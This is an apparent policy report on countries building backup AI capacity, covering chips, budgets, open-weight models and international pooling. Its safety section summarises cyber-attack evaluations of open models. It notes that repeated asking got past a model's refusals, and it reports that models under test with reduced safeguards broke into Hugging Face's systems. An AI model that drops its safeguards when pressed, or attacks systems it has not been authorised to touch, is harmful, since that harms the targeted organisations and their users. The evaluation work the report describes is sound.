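The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for roughly 90%. Countries outside the top ten rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars each. These totals include plans and signed contracts as well as money already spent, so they indicate ambition better than capacity.

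More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but a project can leave its suppliers out of the announcement.

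A national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of the American stack to another, as CNAS concludes, but that shift can still be valuable. A provider can cut off a rented cloud overnight, while a country that runs its own Nvidia chips would lose only replacements, repairs and software updates after a cutoff. The benefit largely disappears if an American company operates the data centre, as Oracle does in Abu Dhabi.

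### Five national programmes

| Country | Money | Delivered | Still to come | Main remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | Abu Dhabi's government cloud, Falcon models | Nearly all of a five-gigawatt campus | American chips and export licences |
| India | About $1.25 billion for AI, over $10 billion for chipmaking | Subsidised computing, Sarvam and Param2 models | A supercomputer financed by the Emirates | Foreign chips and capital |
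| Japan | Over $65 billion pledged for chips and AI by 2030 | Fugaku supercomputer, Japanese-language models | Fugaku's successor | Nvidia chips, imported energy |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for computing, £500 million for AI companies | Tenfold growth in public computing power | A £750 million supercomputer | American chips and frontier models |
| Kenya | Over $1 billion of foreign investment planned | Training programmes | The main data centre, now stalled | Foreign platforms and hardware |

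The sums cover different things. Japan's includes subsidies for chip factories, and the Emirati figure includes investments in other countries.

The Emirates have spent heavily, but their largest project, a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, is late. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled its one-gigawatt first phase in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). The developer finished the two buildings for them only in December and then began preparing the buildings for use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Those buildings account for 4% of the campus's planned capacity.

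Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will provide about 4,000 exaflops (4,000 billion billion operations a second), roughly 190 times Britain's public AI capacity. But Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user, so most of this computing power may serve an American company's customers. The Emirates gain income and some leverage from hosting it, but their ministries don't automatically gain a fallback.

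*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners want to replace the single campus with smaller sites, some of them underground, because of the Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres in March. Services from those centres were still disrupted in September. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

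India has spread its money more widely, with 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. Its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private companies. This gets chips into use quickly because the government doesn't have to build a data centre first. The programme has also supported the Indian company Sarvam's models, which health and education services already use in Indian languages.

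In February 2026, India and the Emirates agreed to build an eight-exaflop supercomputer in India. Emirati money will pay for it, the American company Cerebras will supply the chips, and Indian rules will govern the data (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). India gets the machine without financing it, but now needs the goodwill of two foreign governments to maintain and expand it.

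Japan concentrates on keeping services running in an emergency. Song and colleagues describe the country's Fugaku supercomputer and family of Japanese-language models as a backup that could continue if Japan lost access to foreign AI. The Japanese company Fujitsu designed Fugaku's processors, but a Taiwanese factory made them. Fugaku's successor, due around 2030, will also use Nvidia chips. Adding them for performance is probably sensible for a research machine, but it makes the successor less independent as a fallback.

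Britain's public computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaflops within a year of its January 2025 action plan. Most of this capacity comes from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about five megawatts. The government aims for a twentyfold expansion by 2030. A group of British companies is also using Isambard-AI to train an open-weight national model, scheduled for release in late 2026. According to Chatham House, Britain's plan separates public computing, private computing in Britain and computing in partner countries. This makes it easier to decide which work must stay in Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski consider Britain's remaining exposure mainly diplomatic, because domestic spending of this size cannot secure access to American frontier models.

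Kenya's plan depended on one large project. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, costing more than $1 billion. In January 2026, Song and colleagues presented it as the clearest example of Kenya's strategy and evidence that a country with limited resources could gain sovereignty. By June it had run into problems with power and policy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reported its suspension in August.

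The original plan allowed for growth to one gigawatt, about two-fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* that a Greek company has since proposed a $1.5 billion data centre there that would generate its own power. If Kenya had first planned a cluster of a few hundred kilowatts, the grid's capacity would hardly have mattered.

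In all five countries, there is less evidence of results than of spending. Governments publish how many chips they have bought, but rarely report whether patients get treatment sooner or whether a service kept working when officials disconnected the foreign model.

### A ten-year plan for $200 million

A country of 20 million people with $200 million to spend over ten years, or $1 per person a year, couldn't afford everything in the portfolio. Spending $20 million a year on testing and skilled people, well within Woodward and Rogoyski's range, would use the entire budget.

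France bought a 112-chip system for about $26 million in 2024, or $236,000 per chip, including the surrounding equipment. At that price, two 64-chip clusters at separate sites, each the minimum size for running Kimi K3, would cost about $30 million. The country would have to replace them once.

| Item | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| Two 64-chip clusters, replaced once | $60 million |
| Buildings, electricity, storage and repairs | $25 million |
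| 60 engineers, testers and security staff at $50,000 a year | $30 million |
| Scholarships and training for officials | $20 million |
| Five adapted models at $3 million each | $15 million |
| Data law, auditors and digital records | $10 million |
| Foreign AI subscriptions and software for public services | $30 million |
| Reserve | $10 million |

In the first year, the government would hire staff and list the services that rely on foreign AI. It would buy both clusters in the second year and hold its first drill in the third, disconnecting the foreign models for a day. Every two years, it would adapt a newer open model. It would replace the clusters in the seventh year, when the same money should buy about seven times as much performance if chips keep improving at the current rate.

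Two clusters could serve thousands of officials, but not the whole population. This estimate assumes that each chip produces 300 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and that an answer takes 2,000 tokens, including the model's intermediate reasoning. The 128 chips would then produce about 19 answers a second, or 550,000 in an eight-hour day. That is enough for nearly 28,000 officials to ask 20 questions each. If every resident asked one question during those eight hours, the country would need 36 times as many chips. Using smaller models for simple tasks would let the same chips answer many more questions.

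If foreign AI and cloud services were cut off, the country could still use AI for tax documents, benefit claims, summaries of patient records, official translation and basic monitoring of government networks. Its defence against the most skilled hackers would get worse. Private companies and households would lose their foreign assistants. Public services would also lose AI if their software or login systems ran on a foreign cloud, even if the model itself ran at home.

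The clusters should also survive a long embargo. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the country could buy no replacements, 99 of the 128 would still work after five years. That is enough to run one full copy of Kimi K3 and keep 35 chips for smaller models or spare parts, provided engineers can move chips between the sites.

The plan leaves out frontier training, chipmaking and a free assistant for the public. It also leaves out a permanent training cluster, because the 1,024 chips SK Telecom started with would cost $242 million at the French price. The country could afford to rent chips for a single training run, but adapting an open model would usually produce a better model for less money.

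The price of chips is the plan's greatest uncertainty. Abu Dhabi's government cloud cost about $885,000 per chip. At that price, the two purchases would cost $227 million, more than the entire budget. The Abu Dhabi figure probably covers many other services, but it shows how expensive a complete package from a foreign supplier can be. A government with a small budget should ask for separate prices for hardware, software and operation.

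### Build or adopt

Song and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, argue that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use AI. A model has no economic value until a clinic or factory uses it, and the best models are available from abroad today. They recommend that governments put AI adoption into their economic plans, pool demand across ministries and train workers, rather than try to own every layer of the AI stack.

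The institute has an interest in this argument because its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle. Oracle sells cloud services to governments, including Abu Dhabi's. But the argument doesn't depend on the donor, and Woodward and Rogoyski, who are concerned with security, reach much the same conclusion.

Supporters of building domestic AI reply that adoption itself makes a country vulnerable, especially one that lets its old procedures lapse. Running models domestically also trains engineers who can judge what foreign suppliers offer, and a government that can leave a supplier can bargain better over price.

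The two sides partly agree. Song and colleagues also want domestic inference for hospitals, border control and national security, and hardly anyone advises a small country to train a frontier model. They disagree mainly about how to divide a limited budget. In the $200 million plan, the fallback consists of the clusters, their buildings and half the technical staff, and costs about $10 million a year. If it could prevent $100 million of damage from a cut-off, it would pay for itself when the chance of a cut-off is at least 10% a year. If ministries barely use AI and a cut-off would do only $10 million of damage, the fallback would pay for itself only if a cut-off were almost certain every year.

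A country should build its domestic backup as its use of AI grows. Kenya can at first spend mostly on electricity, skills and useful services, while the United Arab Emirates already needs a backup for much of its government. Ministers may keep postponing the backup because, unlike adoption, it brings no visible benefits. It would help to bar essential services from dropping their manual procedures until their domestic backups have passed a drill.

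### Waste, protectionism, energy and water

National AI programmes can easily waste money. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that many of them lack clear funding and technical expertise. Even a well-run cluster can be expensive if people use it too little. In the $200 million plan, hardware, buildings and electricity cost about $8.5 million a year. That works out to $7 per million tokens if the chips are busy day and night, but about $31 if officials use them only during working hours. A foreign supplier with customers in several time zones avoids most of this idle time.

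Governments can reduce the waste by using the chips for other work at night, such as translating archives or testing new models, and by renting spare capacity to universities. They can also buy in stages, releasing money for the second cluster only when services are using the first. A backup, like an emergency generator, will inevitably have some idle capacity, so low use alone doesn't prove that the project has failed.

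Protectionism does more lasting damage, because a government may make hospitals and schools use an inferior local model to help a politically connected company. Song and colleagues warn that isolation weakens a country by cutting it off from the best systems. CSET adds that separate national systems may not work well together and may face conflicting rules. A domestic monopoly could also charge high prices, leaving users just as dependent as before.

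These objections are strong against a ban on foreign AI, but they carry little weight against requiring a domestic backup. A state can let every hospital choose the best model for daily work and still require the backup. It can invite several companies to run the clusters and let them use any open model that passes its tests. The canton of Ticino's Swiss translation model is an example of a limited preference for domestic AI.

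Energy use is a serious objection to the largest projects. At full capacity, the Emirati campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The two clusters in the $200 million plan would need roughly 250 kilowatts including cooling, about one four-thousandth of what a gigawatt data centre uses. Even a weak grid can usually supply that, with batteries or generators to cover outages.

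Water use depends on the cooling system. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a commonly used average, a gigawatt data centre would evaporate nearly 16 billion litres a year. The two clusters would use about four million, less than two Olympic swimming pools. The French system in the price estimate removes nearly all its heat with warm water in pipes, a method that can avoid most evaporation. A country can therefore have enough energy and water for a fallback even if it doesn't have enough for a data-centre industry, though nearby residents may still face burdens that don't show up in a national average.

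## Open-weight models as insurance

The backup in the $200 million plan runs Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 remotely, but nobody can do that to a copy of Kimi K3 that a government has downloaded to its own disks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer can't change or retire that copy either.

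The model takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the American cloud company Lambda, because Moonshot stores most of the parameters in about half a byte each. It fits on one ordinary hard drive, so saving a copy costs almost nothing, but running it is expensive.

### What the copy leaves out

A downloaded model stops improving. Its developer may publish a better version but has no duty to. The model also can't run without matching software and chips, and the chips still come from the same few suppliers. vLLM is a popular open-source program for running models, and its setup guide *Kimi K3* lists a particular version of vLLM and a recent Nvidia driver. A government should store both along with the weights.

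Engineers can learn little from Kimi K3's weights about how Moonshot made the model. 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (in Chinese), says that the company has not fully published its training data, its training process or the systems that graded the model's answers. While training and testing Kimi K3, Moonshot created more than 51 million temporary, isolated computers for the model to use. Someone with the weights can adapt the model but can't repeat that work. The think tank ORF Middle East says that a free licence does nothing about biases or backdoors hidden in a model.

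The licence can also limit who may use the copy. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. A ministry that runs the model for its own staff is probably exempt, but a national cloud company that serves hospitals and banks may not be.

### The gap at the end of 2026

On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on a general index and the release of an open model's weights with the same score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro only 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading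 American open model, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

These figures show open models at their best, because the gap grows by a day every day until the next release. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. A government that used only Moonshot's models would have been more than six months behind just before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in 2026 at 4 months on its general index, up from about 3 in October 2025. The lag is 6–7 months in hacking and about 7 months on a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly. But AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing all models on one set of tests, since every test belongs to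 a particular era.

For coding, an open-weight fallback may now be nearly as good as the service it replaces. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of practical programming tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These are the developer's own figures, but *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that an independent index also ranked the model above GPT-6 Astra.

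### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

Hacking is a weaker point. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert.

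| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws that led to full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the leading open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average.

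The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get such strong results from them. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, which made it easier to attack than a well-run company's. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. The result on the Chrome flaws is firmer, because if Kimi K3 could take full control in even 10% of such cases, it would have had only about a 1% chance of failing all 41.

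### Sizing a fallback

Kimi K3 can run on eight of the newest chips. The vLLM guide lists eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum, and AMD (2026) has run the model on eight of its own. Moonshot recommends 64 or more for efficiency. According to Hyperstack, another cloud company, the model benefits from many chips joined by very fast connections.

Part of the reason is the model's design. Kimi K3 contains 896 sections called experts and picks 16 of them for each token, along with two that it always uses. The chips must load an expert from memory before using it. If 32 requests arrive together and pick experts at random, each expert the chips load serves only about 1.3 requests. With 1,000 requests, each expert serves about 18.

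Lambda tested a small system of 16 Nvidia B200 chips, which produced 298 tokens a second in total, or about 19 per chip, while handling 32 long requests at once. Each user would have waited nearly four minutes for a 2,000-token answer. At Lambda's rate per chip, the 128 chips in the $200 million plan would serve about 1,700 officials rather than nearly 28,000. Groups of 64 chips should do much better than Lambda's system, but a government should measure this before it buys.

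The number of chips $N$ that a government needs is

$$N = \frac{k\,U q a}{h r}$$

where $U$ is the number of users, $q$ the questions each asks per day, $a$ the tokens per answer, $h$ the seconds in the working day and $r$ the tokens each chip produces per second. The factor $k$ allows for busy periods. Suppose 10,000 officials each ask 20 questions in an eight-hour day, answers take 2,000 tokens, and demand at the busiest time is twice the average. The system must then produce about 28,000 tokens a second.

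Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a 100,000-chip cluster work out at $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. A small buyer should expect to pay more, perhaps as much as the French price of $236,000 per chip. The table rounds up to whole groups of 64 chips.

| Tokens per second per chip | Chips | Cost at large-cluster prices | Cost at the French price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
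| 19 (Lambda's measurement) | 1,536 | $46–77 million | $362 million | 2.0–2.8 megawatts |
| 100 (a guess between the two) | 320 | $10–16 million | $76 million | 0.4–0.6 megawatts |
| 300 (the plan's assumption) | 128 | $4–6 million | $30 million | 0.2 megawatts |

Staffing depends much less on the number of chips. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten staff, allowing for holidays and illness. Another 20 could handle security, testing, repairs and help for ministries. All 30 would cost $1.5 million a year at the plan's salaries.

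A smaller model could do much of the routine work for less. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test, but routine work such as writing tax letters doesn't require hacking skills.

### Alternatives promoted after the June cut-off

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and advertised it as a model that customers anywhere could run themselves. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three as responses to the American order. But training a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day, so the order could have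 affected only its timing and marketing.

GLM-5.2 gives its users the most independence because its licence has few conditions, but they still need chips and rely on Z.ai for a successor. Rio can keep its model whatever Alibaba does, but would need another base model if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions of Qwen. Sakana's promise holds only if Fugu Ultra can work without American models and cloud services. Even then, it probably needs American chips, and a foreign customer who only rents it depends on a Japanese company instead of an American one.

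On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open models' share of traffic rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. But these developers are renting access, which a host can withdraw.

### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public objections prompted by reports in July 2026 that the United States might restrict Chinese open models. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association accepted stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction operates or controls, but not for a copy that an American firm runs itself. Two days later, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell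 closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. By September, the government had decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

A future ban couldn't delete copies in London or Nairobi, but it could make Hugging Face remove the files and stop American cloud companies from running the models. ORF Middle East also expects American agencies to pressure countries that use Chinese models widely, as they did over Huawei's telecoms equipment.

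China could end the supply too. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 two weeks after that article and K3.1 Pro in November, so any controls have not stopped China's leading releases. But the state can intervene even after an AI company leaves China. In April, it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, which had moved from Beijing to Singapore.

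Chinese companies may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Free weights help a company that is behind attract users, but a company in the lead would be giving rivals its best product. Moonshot's licence already requires large hosting companies to negotiate terms. Chinese developers seem unlikely to stop completely while several of them compete for foreign users, but they could easily withhold their strongest models. A country would then need American or European open models, and Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Moonshot's best model.

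### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software as a munition, in a failed attempt to stop adversaries from using it to hide their communications. Researchers kept publishing the methods, and American companies lobbied against the rules. The rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt PGP, a program for encrypting email, by scanning books of its source code. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

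This history suggests that nobody could recall Kimi K3 now, but it is less reassuring about later models. PGP ran on any home computer, while Kimi K3 needs chips that the United States still controls. Good encryption also lasts longer. Banks still use a cipher that two Belgians designed in the 1990s, whereas an AI model falls behind within months. A few skilled programmers could write a new encryption program, but training a successor to Kimi K3 takes a large company or a rich state. One leak was enough to defeat the encryption controls, but a country that relies on open models needs someone to keep publishing them.

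### The safety objection

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards. AISI points out that nobody can do this once the weights are public, and that people can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied when the testers asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment.

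In October, Epoch AI showed how attackers could use such a model. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public in the browser's code but had not yet reached users. For roughly $1,000 each, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, with only one click needed from the victim.

Hugging Face's experience supports the case for wide access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

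A dependent state gains nothing by refusing to download a public model, since attackers can download it anyway. But publishing a stronger model gives attackers something new. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, they will match July's best closed models by early 2027. Governments that fund open models should therefore test them for hacking ability before publishing them, and be prepared to withhold them.

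### Delays, filters and public funding

Developers could offer a model as a service first and publish its weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro, just long enough for AISI and CAISI to publish their first results on Kimi K3. A six-month wait would give software companies time to use the online version to find and fix flaws in their software. But Kimi K3 would then have been nearly nine months behind when its weights came out, rather than three. That lag would hardly matter for translation or benefit claims. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance notes that countries have often not worked out which uses need only "good enough" AI, so many can't yet judge how much such a delay would hurt them. A delay would also be hard to enforce, since the White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models and only Beijing could impose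 one on Moonshot.

Another option is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is probably harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, though a skilled group could teach the model what was left out. It could also make the fallback worse at defending networks. Franzen's article lists software security among the model's strengths, so the cut may have been modest.

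Public funding can produce models that others can rebuild. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus, by contrast, published the model's data and training code as well as its weights. Apertus is well below the frontier, but engineers elsewhere could train a successor even if every company stopped publishing its models. Several countries could share the cost of a stronger model. A single country can start with a few engineers who download each good release from China, the United States and Europe, check it for hidden flaws and keep a working copy.

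## Pooling computing power and models between countries

Few countries could afford a data centre with 100,000 AI chips on their own, but ten countries together could. Governments can pool AI resources in four ways, each requiring more commitment than the last: buying together, sharing data centres, building an open model, or founding a developer that competes at the frontier. Pooling lowers the cost for each member, but members then depend on one another to keep paying and to agree on who uses the machines.

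### Four degrees of pooling

| Form | Rough cost | Fewest members | Time needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint purchasing | Some staff and legal work, plus each member's orders | Two | Months to two years | Members agree on terms, and each chooses how much to buy |
| Shared data centre | €500 million to €5 billion | A host and one paying partner | Two to four years | A board, usually with votes weighted by payment |
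| Shared open model | Under $1 million to about $100 million | One lead laboratory and partners with data | One to two years | The lead laboratory |
| Joint frontier developer | Several billion dollars in the first year, then rising fast | Three or four rich economies | Five years or more | Governments set the budget, and managers decide the rest |

Joint purchasing is the easiest form of pooling to start because members can get better prices and delivery dates without building anything. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy advanced chips together and stockpile them. But chips improve so fast that a chip stored for two years would lose more than half its value. Members would do better to keep the spare chips running and agree on who gets them in an emergency.

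Data centres range from JUPITER, a German supercomputer that cost about €500 million including six years of operation, to the European Union's planned "gigafactories". A shared open model costs much less and is the easiest arrangement to leave, because every member can keep a copy.

A joint frontier developer would be much more expensive. If it spent about $4 billion a year on compute, a tenth of what a leader like Anthropic spends, it would be about ten months behind, by the lag formula used earlier. If training costs kept growing at the current rate, it would need $49 billion a year two years later to stay ten months behind. Companies may manage smaller mergers without waiting for governments. In April 2026, Fortune described a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as a sign of a counterweight to the United States and China.

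### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

The EU and more than 30 countries run the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for researchers, companies and public bodies to share. By July 2026 it had deployed 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 "AI factories", which give small companies free support, according to its announcement *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

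EuroHPC JU owns its largest machines. Under its 2021 founding regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each one, and the host country or group of countries pays the rest. EuroHPC JU's board sets the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time, and the hosts allocate the rest. EU law, supplemented by the host country's law, governs the hosting agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes.

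The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds half the votes on the board, and nothing can pass without it. How countries divide the other half depends on the decision. They have equal votes on membership and the administrative budget. To choose a host, the Commission needs the support of 55% of the EU's member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. When the board buys a particular machine, countries vote in proportion to what they are paying towards it, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. A country can leave on six months' notice, but it still owes its share of whatever the board approved before then.

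The planned gigafactories are much larger, and private consortia will own them. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describes up to seven sites, each costing at least €4–5 billion. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators (AI chips) and three at least 100,000, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The minimum for all seven, 600,000, is slightly less than the number smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025.

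The EU and its member states will buy computing time from these sites for five years. The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match the EU's payment. Each country allocates the time it has bought, and a country that commits no money can't take part in the joint purchase, according to EuroHPC JU. The consortium sells the remaining time commercially.

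The EU's AI gigafactories and their core data must remain under EU jurisdiction, and the sites must use European-controlled software within four years of opening. But Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that large American cloud companies can be major customers, and that the services they sell from a gigafactory can be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, though the operator must still screen the users of those services. Europe would gain useful capacity under its own law, but American companies could control much of what runs on it.

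Funding is uncertain too. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that no bids had arrived by late October, when officials moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. In November, they gave bidders for the four smaller sites until February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners will have up to 18 months to open their sites, so the first will probably start work in 2028, three years after the EU announced the programme.

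### Pooling outside the EU

Latin America has concentrated on a shared model. Chile's national AI centre led institutions from about 15 countries in building Latam-GPT, which it presented in February 2026. The project cost only about half a million dollars because the developers adapted Meta's Llama model on Amazon's cloud. Latam-GPT covers the region's history and culture more fully, but it is still built on a foreign model.

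In South-East Asia, Singapore pays for SEA-LION, a family of open models for the region's languages. One recent version builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Neighbouring countries can use the models without helping to fund them, but they have little say over them. The region's governments have been negotiating a digital trade agreement, but *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) notes that it includes no shared computing, joint testing of models or collective purchasing.

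In Kigali in April 2025, African governments endorsed a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and charitable money and spend part of it on computing infrastructure. A shared computing cluster would suit countries with too little demand to fully use one of their own, but it would need fast connections across borders and reliable electricity at the host site.

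The United Arab Emirates is financing a supercomputer in India through a partnership between the two countries rather than a regional pool. The two governments formalised the deal in May 2026, according to Joshi, and the Emirati state-owned company G42 is one of the partners. Indian rules will apply to the data, but it is less clear who will own the machine and allocate time on it. If G42 owns it, India could keep its data safe and still lose access to the computer in a dispute.

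Countries can also share the work of running a model. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how laboratories and cloud companies pooled computing power to offer Switzerland's open model Apertus to users around the world. The Dhaka Courier, which also ran the article, lists providers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia. If one stopped, the others could take over its requests. But the Swiss providers include Amazon, so the network relies partly on an American company.

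### Proposals for a third stack

Some analysts want to combine such projects into a "third stack" built on open models and varied hardware, as an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that open models would let middle powers adapt AI to their own needs. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance thinks a third stack is viable only if its members agree on common standards for buying and using AI, so that they can pool their purchasing power.

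Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) proposes a coalition led by Europe, with partners such as Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Supporters of a European stack want to invest €300 billion over ten years. Brookings would ideally include the United States, and it suggests starting from the Global Partnership on AI, an existing body. American membership would give the coalition better technology, but it would also make the coalition dependent on the US government, whose decisions it wants protection from.

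A year later, Brookings made a narrower proposal. Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and other critical systems, where buyers care about who controls a product as well as its price. They would share large training runs, testing and computing, while each country kept control of its own applications. Factories could help train a shared model without sending their raw data elsewhere. Members would also promise to buy from one another, which would give suppliers enough customers to raise money.

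The narrower plan is more convincing because these countries already make robots, cars and industrial machinery, and have decades of data on how factories work. It would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings thinks existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. The plan also wouldn't supply chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

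### A shared spare wheel

García-Herrero and Dutta, writing for the Portulans Institute, argue that a coalition needs only limited computing capacity of its own. They compare it to a spare wheel that gets the driver to the next exit. Members would keep buying American chips and models in normal times. If a supplier cut them off, they could move critical work to the shared machines and negotiate without their services collapsing. They would still be dependent, but the dependence would be reversible.

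García-Herrero and Dutta also think this would make withdrawal costlier for the supplier. Suppose the members spend €4 billion a year on foreign AI and a supplier withdraws for three months. If they have no alternative, they return as soon as they can, and the supplier loses about €1 billion in sales. If the shared system works well enough that a fifth of the business never returns, the supplier loses another €800 million every year. The supplier also has less to gain, because members whose hospitals and tax offices still work have less reason to give in to its demands.

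This works best against a government that wants concessions. The American officials behind the June 2026 order cited security instead, so a European backup would probably not have changed their minds, but it would have limited the damage.

Countries that pool computing power would still need as large a combined reserve to withstand a worldwide cut-off, because every member would need its full share of the machines at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses with a modest fund because few houses burn down at the same time. Pooling saves money mainly through shared engineers, shared buildings and bulk discounts. If a cut-off targeted only one member, the others could lend it computing time.

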